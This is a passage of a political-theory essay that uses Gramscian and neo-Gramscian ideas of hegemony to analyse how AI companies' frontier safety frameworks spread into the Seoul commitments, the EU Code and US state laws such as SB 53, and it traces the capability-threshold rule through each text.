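# Neo-Gramscian hegemony and the spread of AI developers' safety norms: what the theory explains and where open-weight models break it

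## Safety frameworks and the question of consent

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its AI models for and what it will do if it finds them. A nonprofit research group introduced the idea, and private companies were the first to adopt it, starting with Anthropic, an American AI company that published the first framework in September 2023. Three years later, the European Union and three US states have built their rules for the largest AI developers around such documents, and twenty companies have signed an international pledge to write one. These frameworks are now the common pattern for governing the most capable AI models. Why that happened and who agreed to it are questions for political theory as much as for technology policy.

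The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of general capability. The group has no exact boundary, so lawmakers use proxies. California's law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year face heavier duties. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

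Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. The developer can therefore watch for suspicious requests, cut off a user or withdraw a feature after release. Google did the last of these in February 2024 when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without the developer's further involvement, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. The Chinese company Zhipu released its flagship model, GLM-5, as open source in February 2026, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

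### How one rule works

Safety frameworks consist mostly of conditional rules. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called this kind of rule an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model has capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. According to Zhang and colleagues, he argued that such commitments let people prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on whether it is close.

Anthropic's rule on weapons is a good example because the company has had to apply it. Version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined a capability called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model has this capability if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025),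 a comparison by METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the original policy.

The test has to measure what the model adds, since a novice can already learn a good deal from textbooks and search engines. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. The company also checked how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

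In May 2025, before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not clearly rule out through testing that the model had reached the threshold. It treated this doubt as enough to meet the "if" condition and applied the "then", a package of safeguards called ASL-3. These included tighter protection of the model's weights against theft and stronger filters to make it harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its restrictions. With these safeguards in place, Anthropic released the model.

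Safety frameworks can also require developers to withhold a model or halt its development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. One example of a Critical capability is enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its framework's commitment to pause development when safety measures are inadequate, citing collective action problems.

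The developer writes the threshold, picks the test, interprets the result and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Terms such as "significantly" leave it a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give an example figure, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their safety frameworks, found that a later version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

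Some of the safeguards also require a closed model. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include measures to stop outsiders from obtaining the weights, a protection that a company gives up when it publishes them.

### The spread since 2023

OpenAI followed Anthropic within three months, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined later. Laws came afterward, most recently Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It builds on the laws of California and New York, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), and adds a yearly independent outside audit (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Many of its duties begin only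 in 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Published, agreed or signed | Step | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The first company framework, and voluntary |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (beta version) | The second company framework, also voluntary |
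| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies pledge to publish frameworks and set limits on tolerable risk |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories write a framework as one way of complying with the EU's AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, from January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same text as California's, in force from January 2027 |
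| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | A similar law with a yearly outside audit, in force from January 2027 |

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu's September 2026 count, the newest, has the same twelve, so in 2026 the practice spread through legislation and revisions of existing documents rather than to new companies. The count slightly overstates how much the companies agree. In METR's comparison, all the frameworks except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA contain capability thresholds, which are the "if" in the if-then rule.

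### Whose consent

No electorate has voted on whether company-written frameworks should be the model for governing AI, and no treaty conference has considered it. There were other models. OpenAI was calling for governments to license powerful models in 2023, and a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and pledges by the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper finds that the most demanding proposals in the US states failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry was already doing became law. Nobody compelled the legislatures to pass these laws, and no law required the companies to sign the Seoul pledge. This looks like consent, though the degree of consent differed greatly among states, companies and the public.

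Among governments, the EU and three US states have plainly agreed to safety frameworks, though mostly to their form rather than their content. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. Under SB 53, a company's framework is binding on that company, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the company writes the framework and can change it.

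Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where a company had published an account of its revision, readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from that account. Language models did much of the coding, and no human coded the documents independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Other models recoded a sample and also found that most changes were weakenings. When a legislature requires companies to keep a framework, it does not thereby approve the changes they later make to it.

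Other governments have held back or were never given the choice. The Trump administration has opposed state laws on frontier AI, and in June 2026 it settled on a voluntary scheme in which companies give the federal government access to models before release. China requires security assessments before public release but does not require frameworks, though Zhang and colleagues recommend that it should. CSIS finds voices from the Global South "conspicuously absent" from the process that produced these rules. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had broader input, and Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil were among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no particular policy.

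Company consent is the easiest to document because companies sign public commitments. Twenty signed the Seoul commitments, but eight of them had still not published a framework for severe risks in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of those eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing of the kind.

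OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, while Meta refused. Meta is still bound by the AI Act. Kodama and Chen note that a company outside the Code must show by other means that it complies, and may face more requests for information. Signing under those conditions is weaker evidence of agreement than signing at Seoul was. Still, not all of the support was reluctant. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, citing among other reasons the flexibility the law leaves developers in how they carry out their safety measures.

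None of this shows that the companies do what their documents promise. xAI has published a framework and signed the Code's safety chapter, but received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers grades companies on safety. Mistral, which signed at Seoul but published no framework, also failed.

The public's consent is the weakest of the three, because it came only through elected representatives and only in some places. Edinger reported that SB 315 passed the Illinois legislature with broad support, which is some evidence of public consent. Legislatures routinely set technical safety rules without a referendum, so the lack of one doesn't by itself suggest that anything went wrong.

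California's history fits less well with the claim that voters' representatives chose this model freely. The legislature first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He convened a group of experts and a year later signed SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysis called "very light-touch". Newsom is also elected, so this was still representative government, but the legislature had initially preferred a stronger law.

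In Europe, elected legislators passed the AI Act, but its provisions on the largest models are broad. The detail, including the requirement for a framework, is in the Code. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, as their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains. People in most other countries use the same models without even an indirect say. The public's response is closer to acquiescence than consent, in that people have not organised enough opposition to stop the arrangement.

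Neo-Gramscian scholars of international relations, who build on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, would expect roughly this pattern: a leading group's rules spread because elites elsewhere come to accept them as reasonable, and most other people go along. They use "hegemony" to mean leadership that rests mainly on consent and keeps force in reserve.

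## The theory of hegemony, from Gramsci to companies

Antonio Gramsci developed his idea of hegemony to explain why the approach revolutionaries had used to overthrow the Russian state in 1917 failed in the more developed countries of western Europe. As a young socialist in Turin, he watched the factory occupations of 1919 and 1920 collapse, and by the mid-1920s he was leading the Italian Communist Party under Mussolini's government. The police arrested him in November 1926. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he filled about three thousand pages of notebooks in custody between 1929 and 1935. Much of that writing concerns the failure of revolution in western Europe.

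His answer was that western governments had the support of civil society, his term for the schools, churches, newspapers and private associations that taught people to treat the existing order as normal. The Russian state had little of this support, so a small, disciplined party could seize and hold it. A party that seized the ministries in Rome or Paris would still have faced the institutions of civil society. Gramsci called a quick assault on the state a "war of manoeuvre" and the slow work of winning over civil society a "war of position". He thought a revolutionary party in western Europe had to build consent before taking power.

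Gramsci never set the theory out as a system. His notebooks are fragments, written subject to prison censorship, and their key word, "hegemony", shifts in meaning. He usually meant leadership by consent, but his English editors point out that he sometimes meant leadership and domination together. Later writers added to the confusion. The historian Perry Anderson remarked that the Left invoked no other term so "freely or diversely" (Anderson, in *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci*). A word used that loosely can't be tested against evidence, but the narrower sense, leadership by consent, at least gives something definite to look for.

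### Force and consent

Machiavelli advised princes to learn from the centaur Chiron, because a ruler has to know how to act both as a man and as a beast. In *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, Gramsci took the centaur's two halves to stand for consent and force. He thought both were present all the time, not that rulers tried persuasion first and force later, and he described the modern state as "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion". Under a hegemonic order the police still exist, but most people keep most of the rules without thinking about the police.

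Gramsci also wrote that a group dominates its enemies by force and leads its allies by consent. A group that needs its allies' goodwill and enthusiasm cannot get them by force, so it has to compromise. A group that hopes to govern must already be leading others before it takes office, and must go on leading them afterwards.

While a group is moving the whole society forward, other people follow it more or less spontaneously. Once it has nothing more to offer, the shared beliefs that held its allies together break down, and it turns to coercion, at first disguised and eventually through open police measures. Growing use of force is therefore a sign of weakening hegemony, even when the rules stay the same.

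### How a private interest becomes a general one

Gramsci described three levels of awareness in a group that comes to lead others. At the lowest, the economic-corporate level, people support others in their own trade. A manufacturer supports another manufacturer but feels no tie to a shopkeeper. At the class level, all members of a class recognise that they share economic interests. They begin to demand things from the state, such as equal legal rights or a part in making laws, but leave the basic structure of society as it is. At the hegemonic level, the group comes to see its interests as shared by other groups and argues for them on what Gramsci called a "universal" plane. The group's growth now appears to drive the development of the whole nation.

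The same levels apply to AI companies. A company that lobbies against a rule because the rule would cost it money is acting at the economic-corporate level. If the whole industry campaigned for cheaper electricity for data centres, it would be acting on class interest. A company that presents its own method of testing models as protection for the public, and hopes that competitors and governments will adopt it, is making a hegemonic claim.

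Such a claim has to be partly true to work. In Gramsci's account the leading group makes real sacrifices to hold its position, and its interests prevail "only up to a certain point", short of narrow economic selfishness. Evidence that AI companies have accepted burdensome rules is therefore consistent with the theory. Stronger evidence against it would be a concession that reached the source of their power, such as, perhaps, a rule taking away a frontier developer's decision to train or release a model.

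When these compromises last, they produce a historic bloc, in which social groups share material interests, institutions and ideas. Members of a bloc earn their living in connected ways, meet in the same organisations and describe the world in the same terms, and each of these ties strengthens the others. This makes a bloc deeper than a coalition, which can form around one vote and dissolve the next day. Gramsci did not reduce ideas to economic interests, or interests to ideas. Anyone who claims to have found a historic bloc therefore has to show all three kinds of tie, because a shared vocabulary or source of money is not enough by itself.

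### The people who do the persuading

Gramsci argued that intellectuals hold a bloc together, and he used the term "intellectuals" far more broadly than most people do. He wrote that an industrialist creates alongside himself the technician, the specialist in political economy and the organisers of a new culture and a new legal system. These are organic intellectuals, who give a social group its ideas, techniques and organisation, whatever their job title. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists managers, bureaucrats and scientists among organic intellectuals. Gramsci contrasted them with traditional intellectuals, such as philosophers and the clergy, whose prestige comes from an earlier period and who think of themselves as independent.

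Gramsci's main example was the Moderates, the liberal monarchist party that led the unification of Italy in the nineteenth century. Many of them were both political thinkers and landowners, estate managers or company bosses. The country's teachers and administrators came to them because they belonged to the class that was visibly getting things done and could offer work in education and government. The Moderates had no master plan for winning these people over. The process needs no conspiracy, and the intellectuals in it can be entirely sincere.

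Gramsci also scorned a lazy version of the argument. Some Marxists thought that finding a political movement's rich backers was enough to explain it, and that its leaders must be frauds and its followers fools. He accepted that money made a movement stronger, but thought this analysis left unexplained why the movement's ideas persuaded anybody. His warning applies to AI safety, where it is often easy to find out who paid for research. A grant or a salary from a developer shows a connection, but it doesn't show that the research is wrong, or that officials adopted its conclusions because of who paid.

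### Change without a popular movement

Gramsci used the phrase "passive revolution" for countries where the ruling group fails to lead. He borrowed it from Vincenzo Cuoco, a Neapolitan writer who had used it to describe the short-lived republic of 1799. Educated Neapolitans had founded that republic on French models, with the support of French armies and without mass participation. Gramsci thought Italian unification had happened in much the same way. The northern industrialists were too weak to lead the country alone, so they allied with the southern landowners. The landowners kept their position, and the peasants never got the land reform that might have given them a stake in the new state.

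The Moderates kept control afterwards through *trasformismo*, the absorption of opponents so that they no longer threaten the leading group. In Gramsci's chronology, opposition politicians crossed over individually between 1860 and 1900, and in whole groups after 1900. He compared the effect to a beheading because the opposition lost the people who could have led it. Those absorbed may see it as success, since they gain office and some influence over policy.

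Later writing uses "passive revolution" and *trasformismo* in overlapping ways. For Robert Cox, the political scientist who brought Gramsci into international relations, passive revolution describes a society where no class has achieved hegemony. David Levy and Daniel Egan, who applied the theory to companies, defined it as reform from above in which the leading alliance concedes something in order to keep the essentials. Cox therefore treats passive revolution as a sign that hegemony is missing, while Levy and Egan treat it as a way of defending hegemony. A writer who switches between these definitions can fit almost any reform to the theory. It is safer to keep "passive revolution" for change that comes from outside or above and leaves the old holders of power in place, and to use *trasformismo* for concessions that tame an opponent.

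Opposition becomes a counter-hegemony only when it has its own social base, institutions and ideas. Gramsci's example of failure was the Action Party, the republicans around Mazzini and Garibaldi. They had famous leaders and considerable popular sympathy but no programme for the peasantry, so they ended up following the Moderates. By this standard, critics who object to safety frameworks in open letters remain dissenters unless they also have members or voters behind them, organisations independent of the developers, and a worked-out alternative way of governing AI.

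### From nations to a world order

Cox (1983) borrowed from Gramsci in *Gramsci, hegemony, and international relations*, though he admitted that Gramsci "did not have very much to say directly about international relations". Cox had spent much of his career at the International Labour Organization and wanted to understand what such bodies do. In *Social Forces, States and World Orders* (1981), he had described a world order as a combination of material capabilities (wealth, technology and armed force), ideas (including most participants' shared view of what a proper order is) and the institutions that administer the order. He called an order hegemonic when the three fit together and the institutions appear to serve everyone rather than one country.

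In his 1983 essay, which later appeared in Spanish as *Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales* (Cox, 2016), Cox described a hegemonic state as one that founds an order most other states find compatible with their own interests. The order also links social classes in different countries through a shared way of producing and trading. Most diplomats use "hegemon" in the ordinary sense of a country that dominates others, which Cox called domination instead.

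Cox divided the previous century and a half into periods, and called the dates provisional.

- From 1845 to 1875 the world economy was hegemonic, with Britain at its centre. Free trade, the gold standard and the doctrine of comparative advantage all suited British industry, but economists stated them as universal truths and other countries gradually took them up. The British navy stood behind them and could make peripheral countries obey the rules of the market.
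- From 1875 to 1945 there was no hegemony. Rivals challenged Britain, governments turned to tariffs, the gold standard eventually fell, and two world wars followed.
- From 1945 to 1965 the United States led a second hegemonic order, with institutions better suited to societies that would no longer put up with mass unemployment.
- After about 1965 that order worked less and less well, and Cox left its successor open.

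The theory counts a period as hegemonic only if other governments treat the leading country's doctrines as common sense. Britain was still very powerful in 1900, but other governments had stopped treating its doctrines this way, so the theory does not count that period as hegemonic.

Hegemony begins when a class wins leadership inside its own country, usually after a deep social and economic change. Its institutions, technology and culture then become models that people elsewhere copy. Cox called the countries where the model originates the core and those that receive it the periphery. Rules at the core grow out of local industries and political fights. They reach the periphery as a passive revolution, in which educated people pick up ideas developed elsewhere and governments adopt parts of the model without disturbing those already in power. Because economic and cultural elements spread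 more easily than political ones, hegemony is firm and consistent at the core but full of contradictions on the periphery.

International organisations carry much of this traffic. Cox gave five features that show their part in a hegemonic order:

1. They embody rules that help the order expand. The rules bend enough to let weaker interests adjust. The monetary institutions set up at Bretton Woods in 1944 gave governments more room to deal with unemployment than the gold standard had, provided that national policy stayed consistent with a liberal world economy.
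2. They are products of the order. The leading state usually starts them, or at least has to support them, and it consults a few second-rank countries before the rest. Formal voting may favour the powerful, as at the International Monetary Fund, or give each state one vote. An informal hierarchy operates in both cases.
3. They legitimate the order's norms. When the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, recommended monetarism, it strengthened politicians who wanted to fight inflation against colleagues who worried more about jobs.
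4. They co-opt elites from peripheral countries. Talented people join in the hope of changing the system from inside and end up carrying parts of it home. Cox compared hegemony to a pillow that absorbs blows until the attacker finds it comfortable to lie on.
5. They absorb opposing ideas. "Self-reliance" began as a demand by poor countries to develop independently of the world economy. International agencies later used it for programmes that helped the rural poor look after themselves, which relieved the world economy of people it could not employ.

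The fifth feature extends *trasformismo* from people to ideas. In the self-reliance example, the term stayed the same but the demand attached to it changed. This suggests that a researcher can detect the process by comparing what the original critics asked for with what the institution later did under the same name.

Any one of these features is weak evidence, because almost every international body legitimates some norm and most try to recruit from poor countries. Cox's account becomes informative when the features occur together and all favour the interests of groups at the core. He also said that participation by delegates from the periphery would threaten the order only if they had an organised movement behind them at home.

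Stephen Gill, Cox's colleague at York University in Toronto, studied the people who hold such an order together across borders. His best-known case was the Trilateral Commission, a private forum founded in 1973 that brings together business leaders, politicians and academics from North America, western Europe and Japan. The Commission cannot pass laws or sign treaties, but Gill argued that it worked as a collective organic intellectual, through which members of different national elites reached a common view of economic policy and took it back to governments, companies and universities. He saw it as one of the places where the market-friendly consensus of the following decades was formed.

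Gill's approach needs to be applied carefully, because elites who meet do not always agree, or may have agreed beforehand. Stronger evidence of a forum's influence is a change in what members advocate after taking part, or a phrase that starts in the forum and later appears in official documents. AI policy has many comparable meetings, but an attendance list alone would be weak evidence of their influence.

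### From states to companies

Cox and Gill treated companies mostly as part of the class behind a state. *Business Strategy and International Environmental Governance* (Levy and Newell, 2002) described them as having political strategies of their own. It presented environmental agreements as the result of bargaining, compromise and alliances among governments, companies and other groups, whereas scholars of international agreements had tended to assume that states make the rules. In this account, business is dominant, but it has to keep defending its position and can lose.

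In Gramsci's theory, the leading group does not have to hold office. Cox noted that landed aristocrats ran the British state for much of the period when the industrial middle class set the terms of economic life. The aristocrats could govern as long as they respected those terms. A company can lead in a similar way if legislators start from its account of what is feasible when they write a law.

In *A Neo-Gramscian Approach to Corporate Political Strategy*, Levy and Egan (2003) describe three pillars that support a company's position: economic (also called material), organisational, and ideological (also called discursive).

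- Material power comes from controlling investment, jobs and technology that a government needs.
- Organisational power comes from the company's own capacity to act and from its alliances, including trade associations and seats on expert bodies.
- Discursive power is the ability to shape how people describe a problem and which solutions sound reasonable.

The pillars support one another, and a challenge to one can make a company rely more on the others. A company can still threaten to move a factory if scientists discredit its arguments, or it may look for allies if its factories matter less. Levy and Newell concluded that power depends partly on strategy. Groups with less money sometimes win by choosing the right moment or partner, so the theory does not explain power by resources alone.

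Levy and Egan developed this argument by studying the negotiations over greenhouse gases, where they compared how American and European oil and car companies responded. Both industries depended on burning fossil fuel, so a binding limit on emissions could shrink their main market.

Companies first responded with opposition that drew on every pillar. Levy's *U.S. Business Strategies and Climate Change* recounts how they coordinated through a working group of the International Chamber of Commerce and through the Global Climate Coalition, a single-issue industry association. Industry representatives took a growing part in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, while some business groups tried to cast doubt on that science. One aim of this international organising was to keep regulation national. *Capital Contests* (Levy and Egan, 1998) explains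 that companies already knew the channels of influence at home and could predict the outcomes.

The opposition began to weaken in May 1997, when John Browne, the chief executive of BP, said in a speech at Stanford University that the possibility of a link between greenhouse gases and climate change was serious enough to act on. BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, and Ford followed in December 1999. More companies began to talk about cleaner technology and about what form regulation should take, instead of whether it should exist.

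In Gramscian terms, the companies had moved from defending a narrow interest to seeking a settlement that others could accept. Flat denial was damaging their credibility, and a company outside the discussion could not influence the details. They gave up the claim that nothing need be done, and in return they kept a say over timing, technology and the choice of policy. Levy and Egan concluded that the usual distinction between market and political strategy does not hold, because the same moves protect a company's sales, technology, freedom of action and public standing. A safety framework, for example, can reassure both a corporate customer and a senator.

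One policy from this period was emissions trading, in which a government caps total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Okereke (2015), in *Neo-Gramscianism*, reports Benjamin Stephan's argument that the European Union's trading scheme was a passive revolution designed to neutralise the more radical idea of a carbon tax. Under the distinction drawn above, *trasformismo* would be the better label. The choice of trading over a tax is also not enough to support the argument, because a tight cap can cut emissions as much as a high tax. Trading neutralised the tax only if it placed a lighter burden on companies. The evidence supports Stephan on this point, since governments gave most of the permits away free in the scheme's early years.

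The climate case has a more general weakness as evidence for the theory. The theory can explain companies' opposition to a rule as a defense of their hegemony, and their acceptance of it as a way to preserve that hegemony through concessions. It therefore needs to specify in advance what would count as a real defeat. For the oil industry, that would have been a rule that reduced its control over how much oil it produced and sold. Accommodation left that control largely in place, so the Gramscian reading of the 1990s is plausible, but one could also reasonably conclude that companies simply adjusted to scientific and political facts. Scholars sympathetic to the theory have raised related doubts, and Okereke concedes that its emphasis on economic interest makes it less able to explain the role of moral values.

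Later work applied the approach to the public rather than to negotiators. *Incorporating citizens*, a study of Australian companies in the climate policy debate, argues that the companies built hegemony by creating common identities with citizens and aligning citizens' interests with corporate ones. On this account, corporate citizenship programmes change what people think a citizen's rights and activities are, in ways that suit the company in the long run.

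Oil and car companies fought climate regulation before adapting to it, whereas frontier AI developers wrote their safety frameworks before any law required one. The climate case is therefore a good guide to how companies reshape a rule they did not want, but it is less useful for explaining how a company practice becomes a rule for everyone. Cox's account of British free trade is closer to that process.

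### Telling consent from acquiescence

People may follow a rule because they think it is reasonable or because they see no way to avoid it, and the two look alike from outside. The difference matters because hegemony requires consent. When people comply because they depend on something they cannot get elsewhere, the relationship is closer to domination.

Gramsci wrote that a ruling class "manages to win the active consent of those over whom it rules" (quoted in Grundy, *What is the Difference Between a Realist and a Gramscian Understanding*), but he also knew that much obedience is passive. What he called common sense, the jumble of inherited beliefs that people rarely examine, tends to encourage resignation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A peasant who thought landlords were a fact of nature had not consented to their rule. Gramsci thought the real test of a set of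 ideas was whether large numbers of people adopted it.

In practice, consent is easiest to tell from acquiescence when an alternative appears. While every available option comes with the rule, people may comply whether or not they consent. Once they can get what they want without the rule, those who consented to it will tend to keep it and those who merely acquiesced will tend to drop it. Cox's periods contain an example. Many governments that had accepted free trade under British leadership turned to tariffs in the late nineteenth century, when rival industrial powers had shown another way to grow. Their earlier acceptance now looks shallower than it did in 1860.

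Suppose all the good AI models come from companies with safety frameworks, and a health ministry uses one of them. This shows only that the ministry wanted the model. Then another developer releases an equally good model with no safety framework. If the ministry asks for comparable safety tests before switching, it had accepted the safety norm, but if it switches without ever raising the matter, it probably hadn't.

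The result is not always so clear. The alternative has to be good enough and known to the people choosing. A poor hospital that gives up a safety check may still believe in it but be unable to afford it. Interests also change, so a government that abandoned free trade in 1880 might have sincerely believed in it twenty years earlier. Dropping a rule is stronger evidence of mere acquiescence the easier the rule would have been to keep. A government that makes a sacrifice to keep the rule gives about the best evidence of consent available.

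Even a clear pass on this test doesn't show whether people accept a norm because it works or because of who promoted it. The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three faces of power: making decisions, setting the agenda, and shaping what people want and believe. If developers have shaped a regulator's idea of what "safe" means, the regulator may freely choose the developers' rules every time. Gramsci would call this hegemony, but the developers could reply that the regulator had listened to a good argument. To tell the difference, one has to look at whether officials weighed other proposals and whether they would have reached the same rule from a different starting point.

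### Predictions for AI safety norms

Gramscian writing on AI has so far dealt more with culture than with safety regulation. In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025) examines the values inside language models. Developers train these models on huge quantities of text, much of it by educated people in rich Western countries. He argues that the models fix that group's outlook in a form that is very hard to change. As evidence, he notes that Elon Musk had trouble getting his own chatbot, Grok, to agree with him, so Musk's programmers wrote the desired answers into its instructions. Zuckerman's remedy is also cultural, since he suggests that people could build models around sharply different values.

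Bahrami (2025) coined "AIgemony" for a form of hegemony that AI makes easier, in which influential people spread dominant narratives that others take for common sense. Bahrami discusses regulation mainly to argue that it lags behind the technology and leaves the public exposed. Bahrami also thinks this new hegemony is unstable and does not automatically benefit the ruling elite.

Both writers ask how AI affects what people believe, which is a separate question from how the rules for AI come to seem reasonable. A model could reflect narrow Western values even if a broad public had freely chosen the rules for AI. Developers could also lead the rule-making while their models reflected a wide range of cultures. The work on companies and climate, combined with Cox's account of how rules spread, is a closer precedent for safety norms.

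The table below turns each step of the theory into a prediction about AI safety norms and gives a result that would count against it. Some predictions test the theory better than others. Nearly every industry describes its preferred rules as good for the public, so finding that AI developers do the same is weak evidence. A critic's proposal that becomes law without its main demand is better evidence, unless ordinary legislative bargaining explains the loss equally well. The hardest test is what governments and users do once they can get capable models without the norms, because their behavior could clearly contradict the theory.

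| Step in the theory | What it predicts for AI safety norms | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A group states its interest in universal terms | Developers present their own safety practices as protection for everyone and accept some real costs, but keep the main decisions about training and release | The rules take those decisions away from developers, or developers defend the rules only as good for business |
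| A historic bloc forms | Developers, officials and researchers share material interests, institutions and a vocabulary, and stay allied from one rule to the next | Alliances form around single bills and then dissolve, or the supposed members share words and little else |
| Organic intellectuals carry the ideas | People connected to developers supply the concepts and tests that officials then write into rules | Officials take their main concepts from people with no such connection, or reject the developers' concepts |
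| *Trasformismo* absorbs opposition | Critics' terms survive in law without the demands that threatened developers most, and some critics take posts inside the system | Critics win their central demands intact, or lawmakers shut them out and concede nothing |
| International organisations spread the norms | Forums led by core countries adopt the developers' approach, and delegates from elsewhere take part without changing its basic terms | Delegates from peripheral countries rewrite the basic terms, or the forums have no effect on national rules |
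| Norms reach the periphery as a passive revolution | Governments copy the wording without a popular movement behind it, and enforcement is patchy | Local movements demand the rules and shape them, or governments build different rules of their own |
| Force stays in reserve | Most developers comply without penalties, and governments use compulsion rarely, against holdouts | Compliance depends on regular compulsion, which would make it domination |
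| Consent survives an alternative | Governments and users keep the norms, at some cost to themselves, when capable models are available without them | They drop the norms as soon as they can do so cheaply |

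## How a company document becomes law

California's legislature based SB 53 on a practice that a handful of AI companies had chosen for themselves. In the findings that open the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it states that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". It also found that some developers reported too little, or too unevenly, to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The legislature thus justified the new duty as protection for everyone.

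This fits the theory's prediction that a group will state its own interest in universal terms. The theory also predicts that developers will accept some real burdens but keep the main decisions about training and release. Whether they do depends on the exact wording of the rules, so this section follows one requirement from a company's document into a statute.

### One requirement in four texts

The requirement is the capability threshold, which is the condition in a framework's if-then rule. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined a series of capability levels and attached safeguards to each. The company would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote Anthropic's description of the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic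 harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

At first, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

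At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a more general form of the same rule. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish the thresholds at which it considered a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. This version kept the duty to stop but let each company choose its own thresholds in place of Anthropic's specific levels.

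Under the safety chapter of the EU Code, published in July 2025, a signatory defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and goes ahead with development or release only if it judges the risk acceptable. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks draws mostly on this chapter and has separate sections for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and for estimating when models will reach higher tiers.

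SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the company applies safeguards in response and reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The statute does not require the company to stop if the safeguards fall short.

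| Text | Who sets the threshold | If the safeguards are not good enough | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic pauses, with an exception for emergencies | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | The company does not develop or deploy the model | None |
| EU Code, safety chapter, 2025 | Each signatory, for risks that the Code names | The signatory does not go ahead unless it judges the risk acceptable | One way of complying with a binding law |
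| SB 53, 2025 | Each large developer, for harms that the law defines | Whatever the company's own framework provides | Up to $1 million per violation |

In all of these texts, the developer sets the danger threshold. Anthropic's policy, the Seoul pledge and the EU Code include a duty to stop, but SB 53, the only statute among them, does not.

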